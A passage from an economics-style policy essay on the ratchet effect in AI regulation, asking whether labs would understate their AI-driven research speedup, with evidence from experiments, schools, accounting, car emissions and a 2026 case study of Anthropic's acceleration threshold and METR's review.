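|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.09 | $0.1 million |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.225 | $0.5 million |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.36 | $1.3 million |

This assumes that better measurement removes only random error. An audit that also revealed how much computing power the agents received would make the distortion harder to hide and could reduce it.

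In the table, the regulator corrects for the distortion, so it still learns more from a more precise figure. This may not hold when the firm knows its type. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (2020) models someone who spends resources to inflate their performance so that a project continues, and finds that too much transparency can encourage so much inflation that the other side learns less.

Reporting every year makes the distortion larger, because an early figure stays in the record. Suppose the regime lasts four years and the true factor stays at 2.0. The first year's figure makes up half of the estimate that sets obligations for year two, a third of the one for year three and a quarter of the one for year four. The lab lowers its figure by 0.45 in year one, 0.25 in year two, 0.11 in year three and nothing in year four, when no later obligations depend on the figure. The measured figures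 will average 1.55, 1.75, 1.89 and 2.00. A regulator that did not correct them would wrongly conclude that the speedup was growing each year.

Bhaskar and George Mailath found something similar for an employer that wants high effort in every period. The difficulty of inducing that effort grows at least in proportion to the number of periods, so high effort stops being worth the cost in a long relationship. In a talk on this work, Bhaskar (2013) explained that stronger rewards in any period increase the gain from shirking in earlier periods.

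A lab's true speedup factor would change over four years, so old figures would become less relevant and the regulator would never finish learning. Cisternas (2018), in *Two-Sided Learning and the Ratchet Principle*, studied a hidden quantity that keeps changing in this way. A market and a long-lived player start with the same beliefs about the quantity and track it through a noisy signal that the player can influence. Cisternas found a ratchet that comes from the learning itself, and applied the result to several cases, including companies that manage their reported earnings.

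### When the worker can quit

Unlike the lab in the example, Bhaskar's worker can leave, and this makes the problem much worse. The job is either easy or hard, and neither side knows which. The worker can choose any effort from zero to one, the employer sees only the result, and each contract lasts one period. If the worker shirks, the employer blames the poor result partly on the job being hard and offers better terms next time. The worker knows the real reason, and so expects the job to be easier than the employer does.

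The employer could try to prevent this by rewarding good results more. If shirking slightly would gain the worker $3 next period, the reward must be steep enough that slight shirking costs the worker at least $3 now. But a reward that steep also pays the worker about $3 for working slightly harder than the employer wants. The extra work might convince the employer that the job is easy and lead to worse terms, but the worker can then quit and lose nothing.

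Bhaskar proved that the employer therefore can't get any fixed level of effort between zero and the maximum in the first period. Signing the contract before anyone has learned anything doesn't help, although it does help in models where the worker later gains private information. A later version of the work, *The ratchet effect* (Bhaskar and Roketskiy, 2023), gives conditions under which the employer can at least get the worker to choose effort at random from a range.

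This impossibility result probably doesn't apply to leading AI labs. It no longer holds if the worker always earns comfortably more than they could elsewhere, because slightly worse terms won't make them quit. A leading lab similarly does comfortably better in the American market than it would by leaving.

When the lab doesn't know its own speedup either, the ratchet usually only weakens incentives. In one of Bhaskar's examples, the employer gets 69% of maximum effort from a worker who cares about the next period and 76% from one who doesn't. In another, the figures are 48% and 55%. But in a third they are 81% and 63%, so caring about the future makes the worker try harder. In that example, effort matters most when the job is easy, so an employer who thinks the job is easy wants more effort and pays more to get it, which gives the worker a reason to make the job look easy. A lab might similarly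 want to look fast if the government responded to fast progress mainly with contracts.

### Comparing several labs

Margaret Meyer and John Vickers (1997), in *Performance Comparisons and Dynamic Incentives*, studied a regulator that compares firms whose efficiency nobody knows for certain. In a single year, comparison helps by separating a firm's own performance from luck that affected every firm. Meyer and Vickers showed that over several years comparison can either weaken or strengthen the ratchet, and that this effect can matter more than the one-year benefit.

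In the normal example, suppose the regulator also sees a figure from a second lab with the same true factor but separate measurement errors. The second figure is further evidence about the first lab, so the weight on the first lab's own figure falls from a half to a third, and its distortion falls from 0.225 to 0.15.

Suppose instead that the true factors are unrelated but both figures contain the same error, perhaps because a benchmark was too easy that year. The regulator can use the second figure to remove some of the error from the first. This makes the first lab's figure more informative, so the regulator raises its weight to two thirds, and the distortion rises to 0.30. Comparing labs would therefore weaken the ratchet if their progress comes mostly from techniques that spread quickly between them, but strengthen it if they mostly share flawed tests.

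### A regulator that chooses to learn less

Noise also changes the ratchet effect when the firm knows its own type. *Dynamic regulation revisited* (Jeitschko and Withers, 2019) studies a regulator that sees a firm's costs, which depend partly on luck. The regulator sets a higher cost target for inefficient firms than for efficient ones, and the gap between the targets determines how much it learns about the firm's type.

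Suppose half of all firms are efficient, the target is $8 million for efficient firms and $12 million for the rest, and luck moves costs with a standard deviation of $2 million. If a project costs $8 million, there is an 88% chance that the firm is efficient. If the targets were $9 million and $11 million, and a project cost $9 million, the chance would be only 62%.

A wider gap helps the regulator set better terms next year, but the regulator must then pay an efficient firm more now to reveal that it is efficient. The paper calls narrowing the gap to save on this payment "signal dampening", and widening it to learn more "experimentation".

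Withers (2018), in *Essays in Information Economics*, proved in an earlier version that the dampening effect is stronger under a fairly mild condition on the regulator's later beliefs. The regulator sets the targets closer together than it would if it could commit to future terms. Because it can't promise to ignore what it learns, it arranges to learn less by asking an efficient firm for less effort in the first period than in the second.

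In the noise-free models, by contrast, a firm that chooses the efficient firm's cost reveals its type completely. *The simple analytics of information and experimentation in dynamic agency* (Jeitschko, Mirman and Salgueiro, 2002) finds that with noise it is best to give each type its own target. According to *Information and experimentation in short-term contracting* (Mirman and Jeitschko, 2002), information then comes out slowly, so the regulator can pay less to firms that stand to lose from revealing it.

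An AI regulator that does not pay labs would not save money by learning less. It could ask for less precise figures so that labs have less reason to distort them, but it would then know less about a possible danger.

### Trials that a lab would rather not run

A lab that doesn't know its speedup can also choose not to find out. Suppose the lab and the regulator both think the lab's speedup factor is equally likely to be 1.6 or 2.4. Suppose also that a careful trial would settle the question and the lab would have to share the result. Whether the lab wants the trial depends on how the rule turns estimates into obligations.

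| Rule | Cost without the trial | Average cost with the trial |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million for each unit of the estimate | $20 million | $20 million |
| The same, but obligations can't fall below today's $20 million | $20 million | $22 million |
| Duties of $10 million if the estimate is above 2.2 | Nothing | $5 million |
| Duties of $10 million if the estimate is above 1.8 | $10 million | $5 million |

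Under the first rule, good and bad news cancel out, so the lab has no reason to avoid the trial. With a floor, bad news raises the lab's obligations but good news doesn't lower them, so the lab would skip any trial worth less than $2 million to it. A lab just below a threshold would also prefer not to know its speedup, while a lab just above one would want to find out.

Skipping a trial could do more harm than understating its results, because the lab wouldn't know its own speedup either. By comparing researchers with and without AI, the trial might also have shown where the AI was making mistakes that nobody caught. If the lab could keep the results private, it would have less reason to skip the trial, but it would then know its speedup while the regulator wouldn't.

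*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) suggests one way to protect experiments. It models a developer that privately learns about a technology's harms and benefits while deciding whether to continue. The rule with the best guaranteed result, however the developer learns, puts no extra tax on research up to a hard limit, so the developer can act on whatever it learns before then. Beyond the limit, the rule makes the developer stop responding to news. Without a hard limit, a developer might keep going on weak but growing optimism, with arbitrarily bad results for the public. The rule resembles a regulatory sandbox, in which firms try out products under lighter requirements.

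### Correctable bias or pooling

The pattern of reports depends on whether labs know their own speedup. Suppose three labs have true factors of 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4. If they are as unsure as the regulator and face the costs in the one-year example, their measured figures will average 1.375, 1.775 and 2.175, so adding 0.225 to each gives the true factor on average. If the labs know their factors and pool by reporting the same figure, as some do in Laffont and Tirole's model, all three might report 1.6. The regulator then couldn't tell which lab was fastest, whatever correction it added.

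Pooling is therefore evidence that labs know something the regulator doesn't. A correctable bias is weaker evidence of shared uncertainty, because the lab in the earlier model knew its factor was exactly 2.0 and still reported 1.73. As in that model, the regulator also needs to know how much distortion costs the lab to correct the bias. If distortion cost half as much as the regulator thought, the lab would lower its figure by 0.45, and the corrected figure would still be 0.225 too low.

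A lab's internal forecasts would be a better test of whether it shares the regulator's uncertainty. If it does, its forecasts shouldn't predict the regulator's mistakes. If the forecasts stayed at 2.4 while the regulator's corrected estimate was 1.8, and later evidence kept supporting the lab, then the lab knew more. A lab might also be as unsure as its regulator in January but may know a good deal more by the time it files its report in December, because it sees its own experiments every day.

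## Evidence from factories, schools, firms and experiments

Someone who holds back can look exactly like someone who is doing their best. Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, wrote that anecdotes about the ratchet effect in real workplaces are plentiful, but that it is hard to show which workers are restricting their output. Some researchers have tried to get around this by building a small workplace in a laboratory, where they know what each person can do. Others look for real rules that give some people more reason to hold back than others.

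Most of these studies measure lost effort. Fewer examine people who do the work and then adjust the figures, which is closer to what an AI lab could do with its acceleration factor.

### Experiments with hidden productivity

Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, ran an experiment in China in which some participants were managers who had dealt with planners in real life. Participants playing firms had high or low productivity, which only they knew, and chose how much to produce. Participants playing planners saw the output and set an easier or a tougher target. A productive firm could get the easier target by producing as little as an unproductive one.

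The experimenters compared these managers with students, ordinary stakes with stakes five times as large, and neutral instructions with realistic ones that mentioned planners and managers. In every version, participants learned to hide their productivity only gradually, and some never did. The larger stakes made them hide it more from the start. The realistic instructions made the managers hide it more but hardly affected the students.

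An AI lab's first report might therefore be more honest than its fifth. But a lab would probably learn to hide information faster than these participants did, because it has much more at stake and its policy staff know how regulators behave. Since the experimenters chose the payoffs, the experiment is better evidence of how people learn to hide information than of how much a real firm would hide.

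*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) tested a job that lasts several periods and in which only the worker knows how productive they are. It found substantial ratchet effects without competition, but these nearly disappeared when either employers or workers had to compete. When employers compete, a worker who has shown high productivity can take a better offer elsewhere, and when workers compete, one who looks unproductive may not get the job.

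A lab can't switch regulators the way participants in an experiment can switch employers. It competes for customers and staff, but there is only one federal government, and no rival agency will offer it better terms for having been honest. Changing employers is also much harder for most real workers than for participants in an experiment.

### Schools that had to beat their own scores

The best field evidence comes from North Carolina. From the 1996–97 school year, the state paid a bonus to the teachers and principal of any school whose students improved enough, and it based the targets on the same students' earlier scores. A school that taught a class very well one year therefore had to get even higher scores from those children the next year to earn the bonus.

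Macartney (2014), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, pointed out that the burden of higher future targets depends on when the children leave. A school that runs to grade eight has more reason to hold back effort in grade five than a school that ends there, because it will have to meet the higher targets itself. When a school ends at grade five, the middle school that takes its students has to meet them.

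Macartney compared about 849 schools that ended at grade five with about 97 that ran to grade eight, using records from 1994 to 2005. The table shows how many points average scores rose after the reform, adjusted for students' backgrounds, school location and teachers' licensing test scores.

| Grade | Schools ending at grade 5 | Schools ending at grade 8 | Gap (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
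| 3 | 6.79 | 6.74 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 7.52 | 7.05 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 8.77 | 7.31 | 1.46 |

The gap is largest in grade five, as the theory predicts. But most of the schools that ran to grade eight were rural, and something else might have slowed their progress. Macartney therefore subtracted the grade-four gap from the grade-five gap, which removes anything that affected both grades equally. The remaining gap is 0.99 points, or 5.9% of a standard deviation in fifth-grade scores. With fewer adjustments, it was as low as 4.7%. For comparison, earlier research found that differences between teachers account for 8% to 15% of a standard deviation.

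These estimates are imprecise. The margin of error around 0.99 is roughly 0.1 to 1.9 points, or about 1% to 11% of a standard deviation. The effect grew to 1.66 points when Macartney kept only schools that never changed which grades they taught. Macartney also found an effect in a similar comparison with schools ending at grade six, but it was no longer statistically clear among schools whose grades never changed, perhaps because only 36 of those ended at grade six. Macartney found no clear increase in the gap between grades three and four in any version.

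The loss from the ratchet was also much smaller than the apparent gain from the reform. Fifth-graders at schools that went up to grade eight still improved by 7.31 points, although the reform may not explain all of that. Macartney attributed more than half of the ratchet effect to teachers' effort and the rest to principals moving teachers between grades.

Second-grade scores hardly rose. They earned no bonus but set the third-grade targets, so a good result only made a school's next target harder to meet. Schools may also have shifted their effort to the grades that earned bonuses. An AI regulator could create the same problem with a trial year in which labs' reports are used only to set their starting obligations.

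### Managers who changed the accounts

Companies also set targets for their own managers. *The Ratchet Effect: Theory and Empirical Evidence*, a paper in *Management Science*, cites more than a dozen studies of company targets and bonuses but very few studies of regulated firms, one of which is about price caps.

Andrew Leone and Steve Rock's 2002 study, *Empirical tests of budget ratcheting and its effect on managers' discretionary accrual choices*, is one of the closest parallels to AI reporting. They found that, in the business units of a large multinational, budgets rose more after a unit beat its budget than they fell after a unit missed by the same amount, and that managers responded through their accounting choices.

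An accrual is an entry that records income or a cost at a different time from the cash, and managers have some discretion over its size. Suppose a unit with a budget of $10 million earns $12 million, partly because of a one-off order. Its manager could set aside an extra $1.5 million in case some customers don't pay. The unit would then report $10.5 million, which leaves out most of the one-off gain even though the unit did the same amount of business. Next year's budget would start from the reported figure.

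The model of a lab's report predicts this smoothing when obligations rise more easily than they fall. But the evidence comes from a single company, and researchers can't observe a manager's discretion directly. They estimate normal accruals and treat the difference between those and the actual accruals as the manager's choice. Managers may also smooth profits for other reasons, such as a cap on their bonus.

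Accounting also limits how long a manager can hide a profit. If the customers do pay, the $1.5 million eventually has to appear in the accounts. But a lab that reports an acceleration factor of 1.7 instead of 2.0 never has to add the missing 0.3 to a later report.

In *Target ratcheting and effort reduction* (2011), Jan Bouwens and Peter Kroos studied store managers at a retail company and found a loss of real effort. Managers who were doing well after three quarters of the year sold less in the last quarter, which helped them get easier targets for the next year. Some of the slowdown could be chance, since a store with a lucky start tends to fall back anyway.

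Some companies avoid the problem by not raising targets. *Earnings targets and annual bonus incentives* (Indjejikian, Matějka and colleagues, 2014) used surveys of companies and found that profitable ones often lowered a target after a manager missed it but rarely raised one after a manager beat it. Less profitable companies tended to do the opposite. A profitable company can let good managers keep an easy target, which gives them less reason to hide a good year. But it is hard to tell from the surveys whether a company left a target alone to keep a promise or because it thought last year's result was luck.

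People also inflate reports. *Bureaucrats, Tournament Competition, and Performance Manipulation* found that the top officials of Chinese cities increasingly exaggerated economic performance over their first term, most in its last year. Exaggeration improved their chances of promotion, and they exaggerated more when political competition was stronger. The prospect of a higher target the next year discouraged exaggeration, but an official who wins promotion leaves that target to a successor. A lab about to sell shares could be in a similar position. Exaggeration is hard to measure because researchers have to estimate what honest figures would have been.

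### Car makers and the technology they said they lacked

The history of car emissions is the closest regulatory parallel, particularly to ARI's idea that once one lab shows a safeguard is feasible, every lab could be required to adopt it. California law similarly required the state's air board to make pollution-control devices for older cars compulsory once it had certified them, according to *California Retrofit Emission Control Program* (2021).

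In 1964 California approved four exhaust devices for new cars, none of them from a car maker. Independent manufacturers had spent some $20 million developing them, according to Time's *Autos*. Commercial Motor's *Exhaust-purifiers to be Compulsory in California* reported that cars sold in the state would have to carry such a device from 1966.

The car makers had said they would be ready for the 1967 models. But the California Air Resources Board's *Resolution Index* records that the state approved General Motors' own system in 1965 for its 1966 models, and Ate Up With Motor's *Before the Muskie Act* describes one that Ford developed for its 1966 California cars. The car makers could evidently move faster once someone else had triggered the requirement, though this doesn't prove that they had been hiding finished systems.

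In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four big car makers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to delay pollution controls, as The Pop History Dig recounts. The companies settled that year without admitting they had broken the law. The settlement barred them from sharing confidential emissions technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981).

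The lawsuit and the settlement are well documented, but the delay is not. Twenty-two states, along with various localities and individuals, later brought their own claims. In *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs conceded that their case did not involve proving any specific delay. An appeals court dismissed the claims in 1976, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's digest of the case (1976).

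The industry made similar claims about the standards in the 1970 Clean Air Act. Its trade association said that meeting them "would simply not be possible", and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) eventually extended the deadlines. According to Amano (2016), in *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change*, a major manufacturer announced two months later that it could meet the standards after all. Amano writes that the companies presumably had the technology already. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, is more careful and says only that analysts have claimed the companies dragged their feet.

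The car makers may also have been honestly pessimistic. A later report for the California Air Resources Board noted that the industry typically objects that new emissions rules are infeasible or too expensive, but that the effects on vehicle costs often turn out to be modest. A company would also want to avoid an expensive rule even if its own progress had no effect on later rules.

Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, models what the industry might gain by investing too little. According to Puller's summary, Yao treats the car makers as a single decision-maker facing a regulator that can't commit to a standard and doesn't know what the industry could achieve. Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, explains that the regulator might give way because enforcing a rule can be very costly to society if firms haven't made the investment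 the rule depends on.

Suppose cleaner cars would be worth $500 million to the public. Building them would cost the industry $300 million if it first spent $50 million on research, and $900 million if it didn't.

1. If the industry does the research, the regulator enforces the rule, and the industry pays $350 million in total.
2. If it doesn't, enforcing the rule would cost more than cleaner cars are worth. The regulator drops the rule, and the industry pays nothing.

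A regulator could fine the car makers for not doing the research if it knew the research would have worked. Without knowing that, it can't tell whether they tried and failed or never really tried.

The 1970s case differs slightly from an ordinary ratchet because the standard was already law and the companies wanted it relaxed. But the incentive is the same, because the regulator decides how strict to be after seeing what the companies have achieved.

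### When rivals break ranks

Yao's model has a single decision-maker, so it leaves out competition between the companies. In Puller's model, several firms choose how much to invest, and the regulator then sets one standard for all of them. Innovation still leads to a tighter standard, but a firm that can meet it cheaply gains if its rivals can't. Puller found that a regulator unable to commit to a standard in advance can sometimes get competing firms to develop more clean technology than a regulator that does commit.

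Whirlpool, for instance, invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter rules. A vice-president of its competitor Maytag complained that Whirlpool thought it could use regulation to its advantage. DuPont, a leading developer of substitutes for ozone-damaging chemicals, planned to stop making those chemicals ahead of schedule. Some analysts thought it hoped to hurt rivals that had no substitute. These examples show that the motive is plausible, but not how common it is. Puller's model also assumes that the regulator can see what every firm is able to do, which an AI regulator can't.

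Amano studied both motives in one industry using Japan's Top Runner programme, which set efficiency standards for televisions. Its rule for setting them comes closer to a fixed formula than anything in AI regulation. The highest efficiency among televisions on sale when the regulator set a standard generally became the minimum for every television sold in a later target year. The regulator set separate standards by screen size and other features, so Amano could compare markets with different numbers of firms and different costs.

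Suppose the best television on sale uses 100 units of electricity, and two companies each have a design that uses 80. The future standard stays at 100 unless one of them sells its new design, in which case both must meet 80. Two similar companies might both hold back their designs. But a company that could build the new design much more cheaply than its rival might release it to raise the rival's costs.

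Amano estimated a model of the companies' costs and choices and found that the companies were more likely to hold back efficient designs when few of them competed or their costs were similar. A later version by Amano and Ohashi (2018), also called *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change*, describes the same two motives. The main weakness is that Amano can't observe the designs companies kept off the market and has to infer them from estimated costs and assumptions about what the companies expected.

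The programme still seems to have worked fairly well. A Japanese presentation to APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, reported that efficiency in every product category had improved more than first expected. But companies that held back their best models before the regulator set a standard would also find it easy to beat expectations afterwards, so Amano warns that a simple before-and-after comparison is likely to overstate the benefits.

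The rule also had exceptions that made it harder to manipulate. The regulator would not normally base a standard on a product that used unique patented technology, or on one so expensive that its lower running costs didn't justify the price. It could also set a standard above the best product on sale if it expected further progress, as it did for DVD players. A company then gained less by keeping its best model off the market, because the regulator might require that level of efficiency anyway.

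### What carries over to a few AI labs

For safeguards, frontier AI resembles the markets where Amano found the most holding back. ARI's plan would cover only a handful of labs, which buy similar chips and hire from the same pool of researchers, so a lab that found a cheap safeguard might well keep quiet about it. The California case suggests that independent companies selling monitoring tools could help, because they would gain from showing that a stricter rule is feasible, as the makers of exhaust devices did.

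Outsiders can't do the same for the acceleration factor, because an exhaust device works on anyone's car but nobody can measure a lab's pace without that lab's data. A lab also has less reason to report fast progress in order to burden its rivals, because under a common standard the obligations would fall on the fast lab too, and it might have the most AI-written work to check.

The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI labs. North Carolina's teachers had to teach less well to keep future targets down, whereas a lab can change how it calculates its figures and carry on with its research. The loss of 5% or 6% of a standard deviation in test scores therefore can't be converted into an expected error in an acceleration factor. The managers Leone and Rock studied are a better comparison, but they worked under far more detailed accounting rules than any that exist for measuring AI progress.

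With so few labs, a regulator might also never find out whether a ratchet effect existed. Suppose it could learn each lab's true acceleration factor after the fact, and that honest reports have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.4. If a new rule made labs understate the factor by 0.27, as in the earlier model, the regulator would need about 35 independent reports from before the rule and 35 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Five labs reporting once a year would take seven years to produce each set. Quarterly reporting would speed this up less than fourfold, because a lab that uses the same method every quarter tends to repeat the same error.

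## Anthropic's twofold-acceleration threshold in 2026

Statistics can't yet settle whether a handful of labs understate their speed, and one well-documented case shows that the question is hard to answer even when a single company is examined closely. In July 2026 Anthropic defined what would count as a dramatic acceleration of its own progress. Over the next four months it described how close it was to that threshold in a public report, a private version of the same report and a filing for investors. Meanwhile, METR examined the evidence from inside the company.

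### What crossing the threshold requires

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, took effect on July 8. Anthropic crosses the threshold for automated AI research if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses the threshold if three things are true of its progress:

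1. Anthropic observes or expects its AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. The pace must also be double that of the fastest stretch, lasting at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much.
2. Automation could plausibly explain much of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, extra computing power or a general rise in productivity.
3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

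"Double" means making two years of ordinary progress in one. Anthropic's example is a developer that normally triples both its compute and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, the gain would be 81-fold in a year. If compute still only tripled, the algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which used to take three years. Anthropic warns readers not to confuse this with doubling researchers' productivity.

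Anthropic decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. Until February 2026, crossing a threshold of this kind could have forced it to stop, but the consequences are now much milder. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched levels of capability with required safeguards and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that one executive explained the change by saying unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

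| What the policy attaches to the threshold | How firm it is |
|---|---|
| Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, regular alignment tests, stronger internal attacks on safeguards | Plans tied largely to public goals that Anthropic can revise |
| Outside review of any Risk Report with important redactions | Commitment |
| Protection of models against theft by well-resourced states and by insiders | Recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to meet alone |

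As in the earlier model of bunching, a lab has less reason to shade its figures when crossing a threshold is less burdensome. These duties are far less burdensome than a halt to training. But the policy doesn't cover how officials would react. They had already considered new controls in the spring after learning what Mythos could do, and an announcement that AI had doubled the pace of AI progress could easily have prompted more.

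Anthropic must get outside review of a heavily redacted report only after it concludes that its models have crossed the threshold. This rule also gives a lab that wants to avoid review an incentive to conclude that they haven't.

### The August report in two versions

Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models as of July 15. An early section discusses an updated threshold for automated AI research, so the company had changed the threshold in some way since its previous report.

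In the public version of its report, Anthropic described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa recounts that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator, a measure that tends to move before overall progress does, implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

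The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate, but it could easily mislead readers who saw only "not yet" into thinking the company was well below the threshold. If a company's best estimate is 1.97 and its likely error is at all large, the chance that the true factor is above two is not far below one half. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), published the same day as the report, repeated the company's view that the work was not yet moving twice as fast.

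Anthropic's next public estimate, in late September, was lower still. According to Mowshowitz, the company estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. This doesn't contradict the 1.97 figure, and the two may come from different methods. But anyone following only the public figures would have thought the speedup was well below two and rising towards it, when Anthropic's private estimate had been close to two since the summer.

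### METR's reviews and the warning to investors

In May, METR had reviewed Anthropic's discussion of automated research in its February report, where Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe to be very low. METR agreed with that conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate, and thought it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked a substantial acceleration that comes before full automation. METR repeated this objection in a second version of its review, which took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make.

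The July threshold covers that possibility, and it was central to METR's next review. In November METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July 15 models was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed what it called the early warning threshold. This is weaker than a finding that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, and close to what Anthropic had written privately.

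That same week, according to Cotra, Anthropic told investors in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The policy covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes, so a firm forecast would arguably have been enough to cross the threshold, but "may" is weaker than that. Cotra compared METR's findings with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had apparently already crossed it.

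Investors and the public therefore received different messages less than three months apart. Some of the difference could reflect real progress, since Anthropic had newer models by November. Companies also have a legal reason to mention possible risks in a securities filing, because shareholders can sue over an important omission. No comparable penalty applied to the wording of the August report.

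### What METR measured

METR published a separate assessment alongside its November review. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny reported that they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

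Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, where someone can state the goal clearly and grade the result. The main public evidence is the benchmark estimate of 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Estimates from other analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate was 1.4 when other developers' models were included.

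These figures don't settle whether Anthropic passed the twofold threshold. Treating the confidence interval loosely as a probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the benchmark factor is above two. METR also based its overall judgement on other evidence that it couldn't publish.

METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but not most of the key evidence behind them. According to METR, Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors speed up. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than they ideally should.

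METR also had to decide how much of the acceleration came from AI. The policy requires only that automation could plausibly explain much of the doubling, so this part of the test is easier to pass than the first. Lorica noted that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. METR thought other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025 but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026.

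The headlines left out most of this uncertainty. AP (2026) opened its report by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. A lab that expects reporters to reduce its careful range to one number has some reason to worry about which number they will choose.

### How a slow baseline raises the factor

A small change in the earlier rate of progress can move a lab across the twofold threshold. The spring estimate of 1.86 is based on Anthropic's benchmark index growing by 15.5 points a year before late 2025. If it had grown by 14.4 points a year, the factor would have been two. A single disappointing model in 2024 or early 2025 could account for that difference of 1.1 points a year, raising the factor even though later progress was no faster.

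Anthropic's slow stretch before late 2025 may have had that effect. nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic was only catching up with OpenAI. If both speedups had pushed the industry's frontier forward in turn, the frontier would now be moving at four times its original pace. Instead, each company doubled its own pace once. This weakens the case that AI assistance caused Anthropic's doubling, since nobody credits it for OpenAI's doubling. METR's view that other factors played a large role in late 2025 fits part of this argument, but its reasons for thinking that AI had taken over as the main factor by October 2026 are redacted.

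Comparisons across companies can mislead in a different way. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives the example of frontier companies' combined revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and at an annualised eightfold rate in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. An index of the best model from any company could likewise rise faster when a faster-improving company takes the lead, even if no company has changed its pace.

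OpenAI's earlier speedup may also be one reason why METR's estimate falls when it includes other developers, since that speedup raises the baseline.

A baseline that moves forward each year would hide a lasting speedup. Suppose a lab gains 15 points in 2025, 29 in 2026 and 29 in 2027, and compares each year with the one before. It would report a factor of 1.9 for 2026 and 1.0 for 2027, though its pace in 2027 was still nearly double that of 2025. Anthropic's threshold avoids this by tying the baseline to the period before AI contributed much.

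### Why the public wording was softer

A ratchet effect could explain the August wording. Anthropic may have expected that reporting a twofold acceleration would bring tougher treatment, from officials if not under its own policy, and so chosen the most reassuring description it could defend. The private version shows that it had a less reassuring one available.

Honest uncertainty explains much of the same evidence. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI, and METR's team was not unanimous either. People who had no obligations to avoid also guessed low. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. But if Anthropic was only uncertain, it could have told the public what it told METR, that the speedup might already have passed twofold.

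Anthropic may also have distrusted its index. Using a few different models or assuming a different break in the trend can change the factor substantially, and a careful company might wait for stronger evidence before announcing that it had crossed the threshold. But that caution would delay its report. The bottom of METR's confidence interval is about 21% below its main estimate. If a lab had errors of that size and waited for the bottom of its interval to reach two, it would keep reporting "not yet" until its best estimate was about 2.5. That would be late for an early warning, and the policy requires much less than near-certainty.

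Commercial secrecy explains the redactions better than it explains the wording. Details of how Anthropic trains its models or which bottlenecks it has overcome could help a rival, but admitting that the factor might exceed two would reveal no method. Anthropic also let METR publish an estimate of about two in November, so it can't have been guarding the rough size of the speedup closely by then, although it might have been more protective in August.

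Even if METR's 1.97 had appeared in the public report, one figure could not have shown bunching, because bunching is a pattern across many reports. A lab whose progress is speeding up will pass through 1.97 on its way to two whether it is honest or not. The next report is due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027 under the policy's timetable. If Anthropic kept reporting figures just under two in later reports while METR's estimates climbed towards three, the ratchet would become a much better explanation.

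METR's access is also evidence that Anthropic wasn't simply concealing its speed. Anthropic's policy didn't require an outside review, because the company had not concluded that it had crossed the threshold. It still gave METR the private report, scores for unreleased models and time with researchers who could explain them, and it let METR disclose that important redactions existed. A company trying to hide its speed would hardly have given a critic the figures behind the 1.97. However, Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and it could still have chosen to reassure the public while being frank with experts.

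In the August report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company disclosed an unreleased model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to.

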